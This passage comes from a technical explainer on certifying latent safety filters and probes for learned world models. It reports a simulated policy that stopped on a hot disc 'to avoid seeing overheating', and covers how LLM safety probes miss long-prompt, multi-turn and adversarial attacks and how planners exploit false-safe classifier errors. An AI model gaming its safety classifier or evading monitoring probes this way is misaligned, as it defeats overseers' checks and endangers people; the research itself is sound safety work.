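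Computing D(z) requires listing the reachable world states that share the latent state z and evaluating h at each of them. The warehouse engineers can do neither, because their recordings contain only images, actions and labels. They can't replace h with the labels either, because if h can take only the values "safe" and "unsafe", a single mixed fiber gives the largest possible defect, and the measure cannot distinguish a slightly flawed encoder from a useless one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* adds that recordings almost never contain two images with exactly the same latent state, so mixed fibers do not show up in them directly. The margin for the perception gap is therefore easiest to compute in a simulator, even though the gap does not exist there.

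Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for a simulated cart and pole, where they knew the true state. They trained 30 pairs of small encoders, and each encoder reduced the state from four numbers to two. The only difference within a pair was that one encoder also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. True safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end.

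| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep the position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Latent-model error γ, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders whose estimated margins left any safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A fiber defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of track, and one of 0.032 to about 6 centimetres. The world model's error, which engineers can measure from latent states alone, did not reveal this difference. On average, the error was slightly larger for the encoders that kept the position.

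The experiment compares what could be guaranteed. In practice, 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track. The exception used a plain encoder, which the table leaves out, and its cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still 0.26. The count of 29 out of 30 depends on α, which was set to 4. With α at 1, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only three of the 30 encoders left a safe region. No plain encoder did so at any value tested. All these figures are estimated from sampled states, so they do not prove anything about any one encoder. The encoders also received the true state as input, which a camera-based world model never does.

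### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used a real robot arm to study missing information in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* They distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the robot's observations do not show whether the situation is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it has happened, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming.

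To create an estimation gap, one experiment had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C, which an infrared camera can measure and a colour camera mostly can't, although visibly melted wax is a clue. A latent safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. It succeeded in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. The labels came from the infrared camera in both cases, and training the failure classifier also adjusted the world model, so the encoder could have learned to keep any information about temperature in the colour images.

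The problem would have been hard to see from ordinary accuracy alone. A linear probe on the encoded colour images classified 87.0% of test cases correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe cases (s) and on unsafe cases (k), was only 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. So s + k = 1.252. If one case in ten is unsafe, which was roughly the share in a related test by the same team, then 0.9s + 0.1k = 0.87. This gives s ≈ 0.93 and k ≈ 0.32, so the probe would have missed about two thirds of the unsafe cases. A probe that always output "safe" would have scored 90% on such data. As long as unsafe cases are the minority, the two published scores imply that the probe detected between 25% and 38% of them.

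Kim and colleagues also estimated that an encoded image removes 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label for colour and 80% for infrared. This gap is much wider than the one between the accuracies of 87.0% and 96.9%.

Missed danger only partly explains why the colour-only filter failed. When the team tested predictions 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model made about as many false-safe errors as the model with both cameras (1.8% against 2.0% of cases), but it raised far more false alarms (14.9% against 0.4%). In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan off the hotplate. In the trials, the colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy left the pan where it was, probably because it had never learned that lifting helps.

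A third version of the filter supports this explanation. It also received only colour images, but during training its world model had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so it had learned to respond to heat, but it still could not detect how hot the wax was. Its encoded images contained no more information about the safety label than before, and it stepped in earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras.

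The team reproduced the problem in a simulation where they controlled what each camera showed. A vehicle starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats. In the colour images, burn marks appear only after the vehicle has left the disc, so a cool vehicle and an overheated one look the same while they are on it. The safety policy accelerated off the disc when it had infrared images. With colour images alone, it stopped on the disc "to avoid seeing overheating", which kept the classifier's output at "safe" while the vehicle overheated.

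In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A probe on the colour images reached 99.4% accuracy and 98.8% balanced accuracy, because spilled rice is easy to see. But before the arm pours, a full bottle and an empty one look alike. Both are safe at that point, but the same movement can cause a spill only with the full bottle, so this is a fiber contaminated for an action. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

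A proof about future states depends on such predictions, so a high probe score on current images is little help. Kim and colleagues reduced the risk by setting a stricter threshold for each model, chosen to allow about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. With a full bottle, both versions then spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials, but the colour-only version managed this only by refusing most of the harmless movements too. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it allowed pouring in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the version with the touch sensor.

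## Probe accuracy outside the training distribution

Even if the latent state contains everything a probe needs, the probe can misread it, because training fitted the probe to particular examples. Researchers call a difference between those examples and the cases the probe meets in use a distribution shift. The warehouse probe can face four kinds:

- New inputs: the engineers labelled images in summer, and in winter the workers wear hooded coats.
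- A changed model: the engineers retrain the encoder on more driving data but keep the old probe.
- Predicted latent states: the probe learned from latent states that the encoder computed from images, but the verifier applies it to the output of the latent dynamics.
- States selected by a planner: the vehicle compares many routes and takes one that the probe reports as safe, so the probe's errors influence where the vehicle goes.

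Much of the evidence on new inputs and changed models comes from language models, which companies already monitor with probes. The evidence on predicted and selected states comes from robotics.

### New inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they developed these probes for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model computes a list of internal numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), and the probes classify a prompt from these lists. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on long prompts in which a harmful request sat beside whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than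 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

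The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose positive scores indicate an attack, and a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, while all other tokens score −1. The average is +2 in a 200-token prompt, so the probe detects the attack, but about −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses it. An attention probe uses a weighted average, which harmless tokens can also dilute. The rolling-window probe averages only ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the request.

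The rolling-window probe learned only from short prompts but was robust to long ones, so a better design can make a probe robust to a shift that its designers have anticipated. Not every design achieves this. One variant that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. People can deliberately write inputs that defeat a probe, and no classifier in the study caught all of these.

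Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how accuracy changes as the test data move further from the training data. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their score measures how well a probe ranks answers by reliability: 1 means as well as possible, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. These are the results for a small neural network reading a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

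| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for testing | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many datasets, leaving out the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The tasks were question answering and summarising. For short answers, the probability the language model assigned to its answer scored 0.57 without any training, which beat this probe in every row except the first.

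Tests on familiar data would not have shown which probe designs were fragile. On that data, averaging the internal numbers over the whole answer scored 0.58, and using only the last token scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. The results were similar with two or four times as many training examples.

Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could predict correctness, so the information was still there after the shift. But the positions of correct and incorrect answers in the internal space had changed, so the boundary learned on one dataset no longer separated them on another. Part of the drop depends on how one measures correctness. When another language model judged the short answers, the score fell only from 0.68 to 0.48 for a probe trained on a different task.

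Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) report a more favourable result in *Legible Failures*. In each prompt, they listed eight people or things with an action assigned to each, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asked the model for one of the actions. A linear probe could often read the right action from the model's internal state even when the model gave a wrong one. They therefore used disagreement between the probe and the model as a sign of an error.

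They compared this probe-based signal with the model's own confidence by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). They froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the kind of distracting text, or the amount of distraction, one at a time. Under each change, the probe-based signal had a higher AUC than the model's confidence on all six models, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it had a higher AUC on five of the six.

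The two studies are compatible because Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the task the same and changed its surroundings, while Stacey and colleagues changed subject, difficulty and answer length together. The favourable result is also relative, since a probe can still outperform the model's confidence when both get worse. That result suggests that the warehouse probe could still work with new shelving or a new floor colour. It is weaker evidence that the probe would work on a building site, where people do different things and stand in different places.

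### A changed model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos trained probes on four base language models to recognise harmful requests. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a "distilled" model whose developers had trained it further on a stronger model's written reasoning. The training set, XSTest, has 450 prompts, and its safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

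In the successor models, the direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest prompt types that the probe had not seen. On OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

A linear probe can tolerate such a rotation because its score depends only on the component of the internal state along its weight vector. In a simple model of the data, a rotation by 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, a little more than this calculation predicts.

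However, AUC measures only how the probe ranks scenes, and a safety proof relies on how the probe classifies them. Suppose the warehouse probe gives two safe scenes scores of 0.5 and 0.8, and two unsafe scenes −0.4 and −0.2. If a shift adds 0.5 to every score, the unsafe scenes get 0.1 and 0.3. They still rank below the safe ones, so the AUC is still perfect, but the probe now classifies both unsafe scenes as "safe".

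Tsatsos found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets, even on the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, even though distillation had preserved the ranking. The warehouse engineers would need fresh labels to set a new threshold, even if the old probe still ranked scenes well.

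All these successors started from the base model's weights. Tsatsos cites an earlier experiment in which probe directions carried over between models only when they shared a base. A warehouse encoder retrained from scratch would probably need a new probe.

The activations a probe reads can change even when the model's weights stay the same, because graphics processors add numbers in a different order when they handle more inputs at once, and low-precision formats round the results differently. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models to classify film reviews and spam, then varied the batch size and the number format. When the probes read activations at the end of a fixed prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

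The changes were larger when the models generated text, because a rounding difference could change one word and so alter the text that followed. The probes were stable where the texts matched, with only 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changing, compared with 12.9% where the texts had diverged.

A change rate of 0.076% is negligible for most uses, and the changes went in both directions about equally often. However, that rate is 760 in a million, and the vehicle's error budget was about one in a million per step. A proof that the verdict holds throughout a box, as described earlier, would also cover rounding if the box is larger than the rounding error.

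### How far the language results apply to robots

The probes in these studies have much the same design as the warehouse probe, so the finding that a good score on familiar data does not guarantee a good score elsewhere should apply to world models too. The specific failure rates, however, should not carry over. A latent state has a fixed length, so it has no direct equivalent of the dilution that made the linear probe fail on long prompts. The concepts also differ, since whether a request is harmful depends on wording and intent, while a person's position is a physical fact that affects what happens next. On the other hand, a language model has learned from a vast range of text, while the vehicle's world model has learned from only one warehouse, so the world model's latent states may be less reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

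Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a case closer to the warehouse. OpenVLA is a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm, though it is not a world model. In a simulator, a black rectangle over part of the image cut the arm's success rate from 57% to 17%. A linear probe trained to recognise the steps shortly before a failure reached an AUC of 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle. When the researchers shifted the image instead, the same probe reached 0.689.

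Even the higher figure probably overstates the probe's accuracy, because the test runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs. With the threshold set on undisturbed runs, the probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, so a vehicle that stopped at every warning would be of little use.

### Predicted latent states

The probe's output for the predicted states z₁ to z₂₀ can be wrong for two reasons. A predicted state may be unlike anything the encoder produces, which gives the probe a kind of input it was not trained on. Or the state may look normal but describe the wrong future, for example if the world model predicted that a worker would stay at the side of the aisle and he stepped out.

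Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a wrong prediction that looks normal. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, and the world model's training data contain no drives into one of them. When the researchers had the model predict such a drive, the predicted car entered the region and then jumped to a safe place elsewhere, so the prediction would not trigger the latent safety filter.

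Their remedy is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train several additional networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These networks tend to agree where there were plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so the amount of disagreement, u, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The failure classifier's score m(z) is then replaced by

min{ m(z), κ(ε − u) },

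where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If m(z) is 0.6, ε is 1, κ is 1 and u is 1.4, the new score is −0.4. The filter therefore avoids the action even though the predicted state looks safe.

The disagreement between the networks has to be measured for the latent state and the action together. In a driving test with no failures in the training data, this disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 77% for a detector that checked only for unusual latent states. Wrong predictions often end in latent states that look familiar, as the jumping car did.

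The researchers also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% |

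The new filter cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary one, but one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues choose ε statistically, from familiar recordings, so that familiar steps rarely count as uncertain. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps that go undetected. They also point out that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

*When World Models Lie* shows how disagreement between networks can fail as a warning. A simulated car drives into a slippery zone that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks were all trained on drives at the old speed, so their predictions agree but are all wrong. The disagreement stays below the alarm threshold until the car hits an obstacle.

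In the method proposed there, the filter measures at each step the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent distances determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value V it can find within that radius. If V is 0.3 at the predicted state but −0.2 elsewhere within the radius, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the distance rose at once, the radius grew, and the car steered away in time.

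One test used a real robot arm and replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received delayed camera images, the online correction rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other three filters, though each condition had only 20 failed recordings. In a simulated task with deliberate timing errors, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures but often got stuck. The online correction completed the most runs.

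Online correction has no formal safety guarantee and reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. A verifier that must judge the next two seconds in advance has no later images to compare with the predictions. Online correction and Skalse's proposal to stop the system at the first wrong prediction can both miss the failure classifier's own errors, which V inherits.

### States selected by a planner

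In the earlier example of the short cut, a planner that picked the fastest route the probe passed chose the one unsafe route among 10,000. A planner that searches in rounds can get there step by step. Suppose that 10,000 candidate routes have passed the probe, that ten of them are false-safe short cuts through the spot where a worker is crouching, and that these ten are the fastest. The planner then searches as follows:

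1. It keeps the fastest 1,000 routes. All ten false-safe routes are among them, so their share rises from 0.1% to 1%.
2. It creates ten slight variations of each route it kept. Variations of a false-safe route cut through the same spot and also pass the probe, so there are now 100 false-safe routes among 10,000.
3. It again keeps the fastest 1,000, including all 100 false-safe ones. Their share is now 10%.
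4. It repeats the process. There are now 1,000 false-safe routes, and they fill every place.

After three selections, every remaining route leads through the worker. The probe has not changed. If it were tested on randomly chosen routes, only 0.1% of the routes it passed would be unsafe, as before.

The same problem arises in a simpler search, where the planner draws N random routes from those that pass and takes the fastest. It chooses a false-safe route with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 0.1% for one route, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

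Both calculations assume that the false-safe routes are the fastest. If they were no faster than the others, the chance of choosing one would stay at 0.1% however many routes the planner compared. But there is good reason to expect them to be faster, because a safety rule adds travel time mainly where it forbids a short cut, and a false-safe error makes that short cut available again.

The effect is more direct when the search maximises the safety score, as a latent safety filter does when it searches for the action with the highest V. Suppose that all ten actions have a true value of −0.1, so the vehicle cannot avoid failure, and that each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or too low with equal probability. Each action then has a 50% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one of the ten looks safe is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

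Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of selection by planners that use existing world models. Their main planner generates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image, generates new sequences around these, and repeats this 30 times. They executed the current plan after every round. In a simulated task with 148 problems, where an agent has to get past a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout, the predicted outcome of the chosen plan kept getting closer to the goal image.

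The experiment covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this figure was at most 8%, so longer searches do not always do much harm. The experiment is only an analogy for the warehouse, because its planners were minimising the distance to a goal, not satisfying a safety probe. But both kinds of search reward errors that make a plan look better than it is.

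These failures were hard to detect from the predictions. In the wall task, the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones with an AUC of 0.51, and all but one of the bad plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image. Checking the actions worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive latent states, then penalised plans whose actions did not match the movement inferred from the predicted states. This raised the success rate from 39% to 76%.

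The cause was an error in the training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. Retraining on corrected data raised the success rate to 82% without any check, so the planner had been exploiting this one unnoticed error.

Replanning also helps. The unmodified planner solved 88% of the wall problems when the agent could make a second plan after the first and each search stopped after ten rounds. But a second plan cannot undo the injury if the first causes a vehicle to hit a worker.

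A low average error is therefore not enough for safe planning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, under which a model is safe if it never ranks the worse of two control policies above the better one. It also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of this condition holds. This gives the engineers another reason to keep plans short.

Designers can also keep the probe out of the planner's search. In the maze experiment from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the planner proposes one action at a time without considering the filter, and the ball brakes if the filter rejects the action. The researchers calibrated the filter on random actions, so its statistical bound does not cover the planner's proposals. Even so, collisions fell from 48% of runs without a filter to 7% with the filter that let the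 ball reach the most goals. Unlike a planner that uses the probe to screen its candidates, this planner could not search through thousands of actions for one that the filter would wrongly accept.

Another remedy is to collect training data from the states the planner reaches. *SAFER* (2026), a planning method for self-driving cars, updates its world model this way. The warehouse engineers could similarly have people label scenes from the routes the planner prefers, ideally staged in a simulator or with dummies, and retrain the probe on them. The retrained probe would stop the planner from taking the short cut through the crouching worker. The planner would then prefer other routes, perhaps ones that exploit a different error, so the engineers would have to collect labels and retrain again.

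## Statistical certificates for a probe

The warehouse engineers cannot prove that their probe is sound, but they can test it on labelled unsafe cases and use the results to calculate an upper bound on how often it will miss new ones. They do not need a formula for "person" to do this. The bound holds only on average, and only for new cases that resemble the tested ones.

### Error-free tests

Suppose the probe misses a fraction p of all unsafe cases. The chance that it catches all of n independent unsafe cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2% and n = 149, that chance is just under 5%, so engineers who see no miss in 149 cases can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%. At the same confidence, a test of n unsafe cases without a miss puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the miss rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Establishing a bound of one in a million therefore takes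 about three million unsafe cases without a miss.

PAC-Bayes bounds let us reuse the training examples to certify a probe, which helps because labels are expensive. They limit the true error rate of a classifier drawn at random from some distribution, using its errors on the training data and a penalty for how far that distribution is from one chosen without the data. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) point out in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that these bounds are much weaker for neural networks than estimates from separate test data. Even with no training errors and no penalty, the standard formula requires about 12 million examples to certify an error rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence.

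### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A probe that misses some test cases can still get a certificate if the engineers raise τ, the score above which it reports "safe". Conformal calibration determines how far to raise it:

1. Fix the encoder and the probe.
2. Collect n labelled unsafe cases that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, d, and let k be d(n + 1), rounded down.
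4. Set τ to the k-th highest of the n scores.

With 199 unsafe cases and d = 2%, k is 4, so τ is the fourth-highest score. This guarantees that a new unsafe case scores above τ with probability at most d.

To prove this, we rank the new case together with the n calibration cases by score. The new case scores above τ only if it is among the k highest of all n + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of being among the k highest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most d. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, add that the guarantee is nearly exact when no two scores are equal, with the true probability within 1/(n + 1) of the chosen level.

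The proof does not depend on the probe's quality. A poor probe gives some unsafe cases high scores, which raises τ and causes more false alarms.

The method needs k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/d − 1. With fewer cases, no threshold is high enough and the probe has to report "unsafe" every time.

| Highest miss rate d | Unsafe cases needed for conformal calibration | Error-free cases needed for 95% confidence |
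|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

Conformal calibration needs only a third as many cases because its guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as future cases. With 49 cases, τ is the highest score among them. Some samples happen to contain only easy cases, which makes τ too low. For independent cases, the true miss rate exceeds 2% in 37% of samples (0.98⁴⁹) and exceeds 6% in about one sample in twenty. The engineers have only one sample, so if they want 95% confidence that their own threshold misses at most 2%, they need 149 cases, as in the error-free test. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states its guarantee in this stronger form, with one probability for the calibration data and another for the future case.

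Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but the warehouse cases probably aren't, because the calibration cases show dummies or simulated people while the cases that matter show real people. Two hundred images of the same incident also provide little more evidence than one.

### From the miss rate to false-safe errors

The certified 2% is a share of the unsafe cases, not of all the vehicle's decisions. The chance of a false-safe error at any one decision is the product

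(share of cases that are unsafe) × (miss rate among unsafe cases).

If one decision in 20,000 concerns an unsafe case and the probe misses 2% of these, the chance that a decision is unsafe and the probe misses it is one in a million. This seems to offer a way to meet the error budget calculated earlier with far fewer labels. If the engineers label 60,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no unsafe case, they can conclude from the rule of three that fewer than one in 20,000 is unsafe. Bounding the miss rate takes another 149 unsafe cases, so the total is about 60,000 labels instead of three million, though the combined confidence drops to 90%.

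The multiplication is valid only if the mix of unsafe cases is the same in use as in calibration. This condition is plausible for a filter that checks actions proposed without regard to the probe. It fails for a verifier, which approves only plans that the probe classifies as "safe" at every predicted step. If the predictions are right, the probe missed every unsafe state the vehicle reaches under such a plan, so its miss rate on those states is 100%, regardless of the rate measured in calibration.

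### A certified filter that cannot see the block

The maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows what a valid average can hide. A planner pushes a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. The walls never move, but each run has an extra block in a random place. The encoders receive two camera images, which show the block, and the ball's position and velocity, which carry no information about it. Each action is a series of five pushes, followed by braking. The researchers call an action a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall at any point before the ball has stopped. In 3,000 recorded runs of random actions, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

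The comparison covered one encoder for each of the three ways of using safety labels described earlier. The planner's encoder was trained without the labels and outputs 192 numbers. The jointly trained encoder has the same design but also learned from the labels. The separate safety encoder outputs only 20 numbers.

The same small classifier was trained for each encoder on the latent state and the proposed action, then calibrated to a miss rate of 2%. The calibration used one hazard from each of 598 recorded runs. The threshold was the score of the 11th safest-looking hazard, so the expected miss rate is 11/599, or 1.8%.

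| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters kept to the certified rate, since the two values of 2.1% are within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, more than eight times its overall rate. Most hazards were contacts with the walls, which this filter could predict from the ball's position and velocity. Its overall rate and its rate for the block imply that the block caused at most about 12% of the hazards, too few to raise the average much. A warehouse probe could likewise have a valid certificate for a 2% miss rate and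 still miss one in seven crouching workers.

The researchers confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action a hazard in one and safe in the other. The classifier's scores on the planner's latent state never differed by more than 0.00016 within a pair. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it accepted 116 of the 600 hazards.

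The overlap measures how closely safe actions and hazards are mixed in a latent space. The researchers divided each latent space into 100 cells and the actions into nine groups, then calculated the share of safe actions that had the same cell and group as at least one hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision for each combination of cell and group must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it accepts none of the recorded hazards. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 cells, it fell to about 85% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the safety encoder. The trained classifiers could decide differently within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of hazards, so the share of safe actions they refused was far smaller than the overlap.

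Refusals also depend on how well the classifier has learned. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position. This is more than it refused with the safety encoder, even though the true state is missing no information.

Finally, the researchers ran the planner with each filter, with the ball braking at each refusal.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
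|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The shares for reaching the goal and stopping short are out of the 109 runs in which the block left the goal reachable, while the shares for collisions are out of all 150 runs. The filter on the planner's encoder reduced collisions with the block even though it could not detect the block, probably because it braked so often that the ball seldom got as far as the block.

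The 2% bound covers random actions but not the planner's proposals, and the researchers leave that extension to future work. The bound also applies to one action at a time, while a run could have up to 60 actions.

### A chain from camera images to safe plans

The maze study calibrates only the classifier. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to calibrate a whole chain. Its planner uses camera images to plan a path through the latent space of a learned world model. It computes a region around each planned latent state in which the actual latent state should stay, provided that prediction errors are no larger than expected and a feedback controller corrects deviations. These regions form a sequence called a tube, and the planner searches for a path whose whole tube lies where a classifier's output is "safe".

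Nath and colleagues calibrate three things by the conformal method:

- Model error: from recorded transitions, they compute how far the world model's one-step predictions can be off. This sets the width of the tube.
- Latent region: they fit an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the recorded latent states, and the tube has to stay inside it.
- Constraint classifier: they set the threshold from labelled images of violations, much as in the steps above.

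Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that the latent state stays in the tube throughout a plan of T steps. For a chosen failure probability δ, they calibrate the model error at level δ/T for each step. By the union bound, all T errors are then within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they are, the state stays in the tube. The theorem assumes that the errors during use are exchangeable with the recorded ones, that the tube allows for the full size of these errors, and that the controller can handle them in a linear approximation of the latent dynamics.

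The theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in a region the planner has checked with the classifier. Classifier error does not appear in the theorem or its proof in the appendix, so whether the robot avoids the real obstacle depends on the classifier being right. The appendix gives a separate guarantee that the classifier will flag a future violation with probability at least 1 − δ if that violation is exchangeable with the calibration images, but no result combines the two guarantees. The calibration images show configurations sampled in a simulator, half of them violations, not states the planner selects because the classifier accepts them.

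The exchangeability of the model errors is also doubtful. The main text describes the calibration transitions as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert recordings that trained the models. If the world model trained on these transitions, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones, which would make the tube too narrow. In use, the planner rather than the expert also chooses the actions. Keeping the tube inside the familiar latent region reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

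Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range of angles. In Cube, another arm had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. In Rope, a pair of arms had to move a rope over a hump. The table shows the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | Full method | Same planner without the tube | Latent safety filter | No safety constraint |
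|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The tube made a large difference on two of the tasks. But the full method had only 35 runs per task, and 35 safe runs out of 35 show only that the failure rate is below about 8%, at 95% confidence. For the cube, where two of the 35 runs failed, the upper limit is about 17%. The certificates allowed a failure probability of 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope, so the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that a single ten-step plan for the rope is safe. The good results for the rope therefore come in large part from the method being more cautious in practice than its guarantee requires.

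Even the labels involved an approximation. The researchers estimated how far the rope sags at each width to decide whether it touched the hump. They also tried their planner on a pair of real robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

### Guarantees for particular kinds of case

The maze filter missed so many block hazards because its guarantee is marginal, which means it limits only the average error over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

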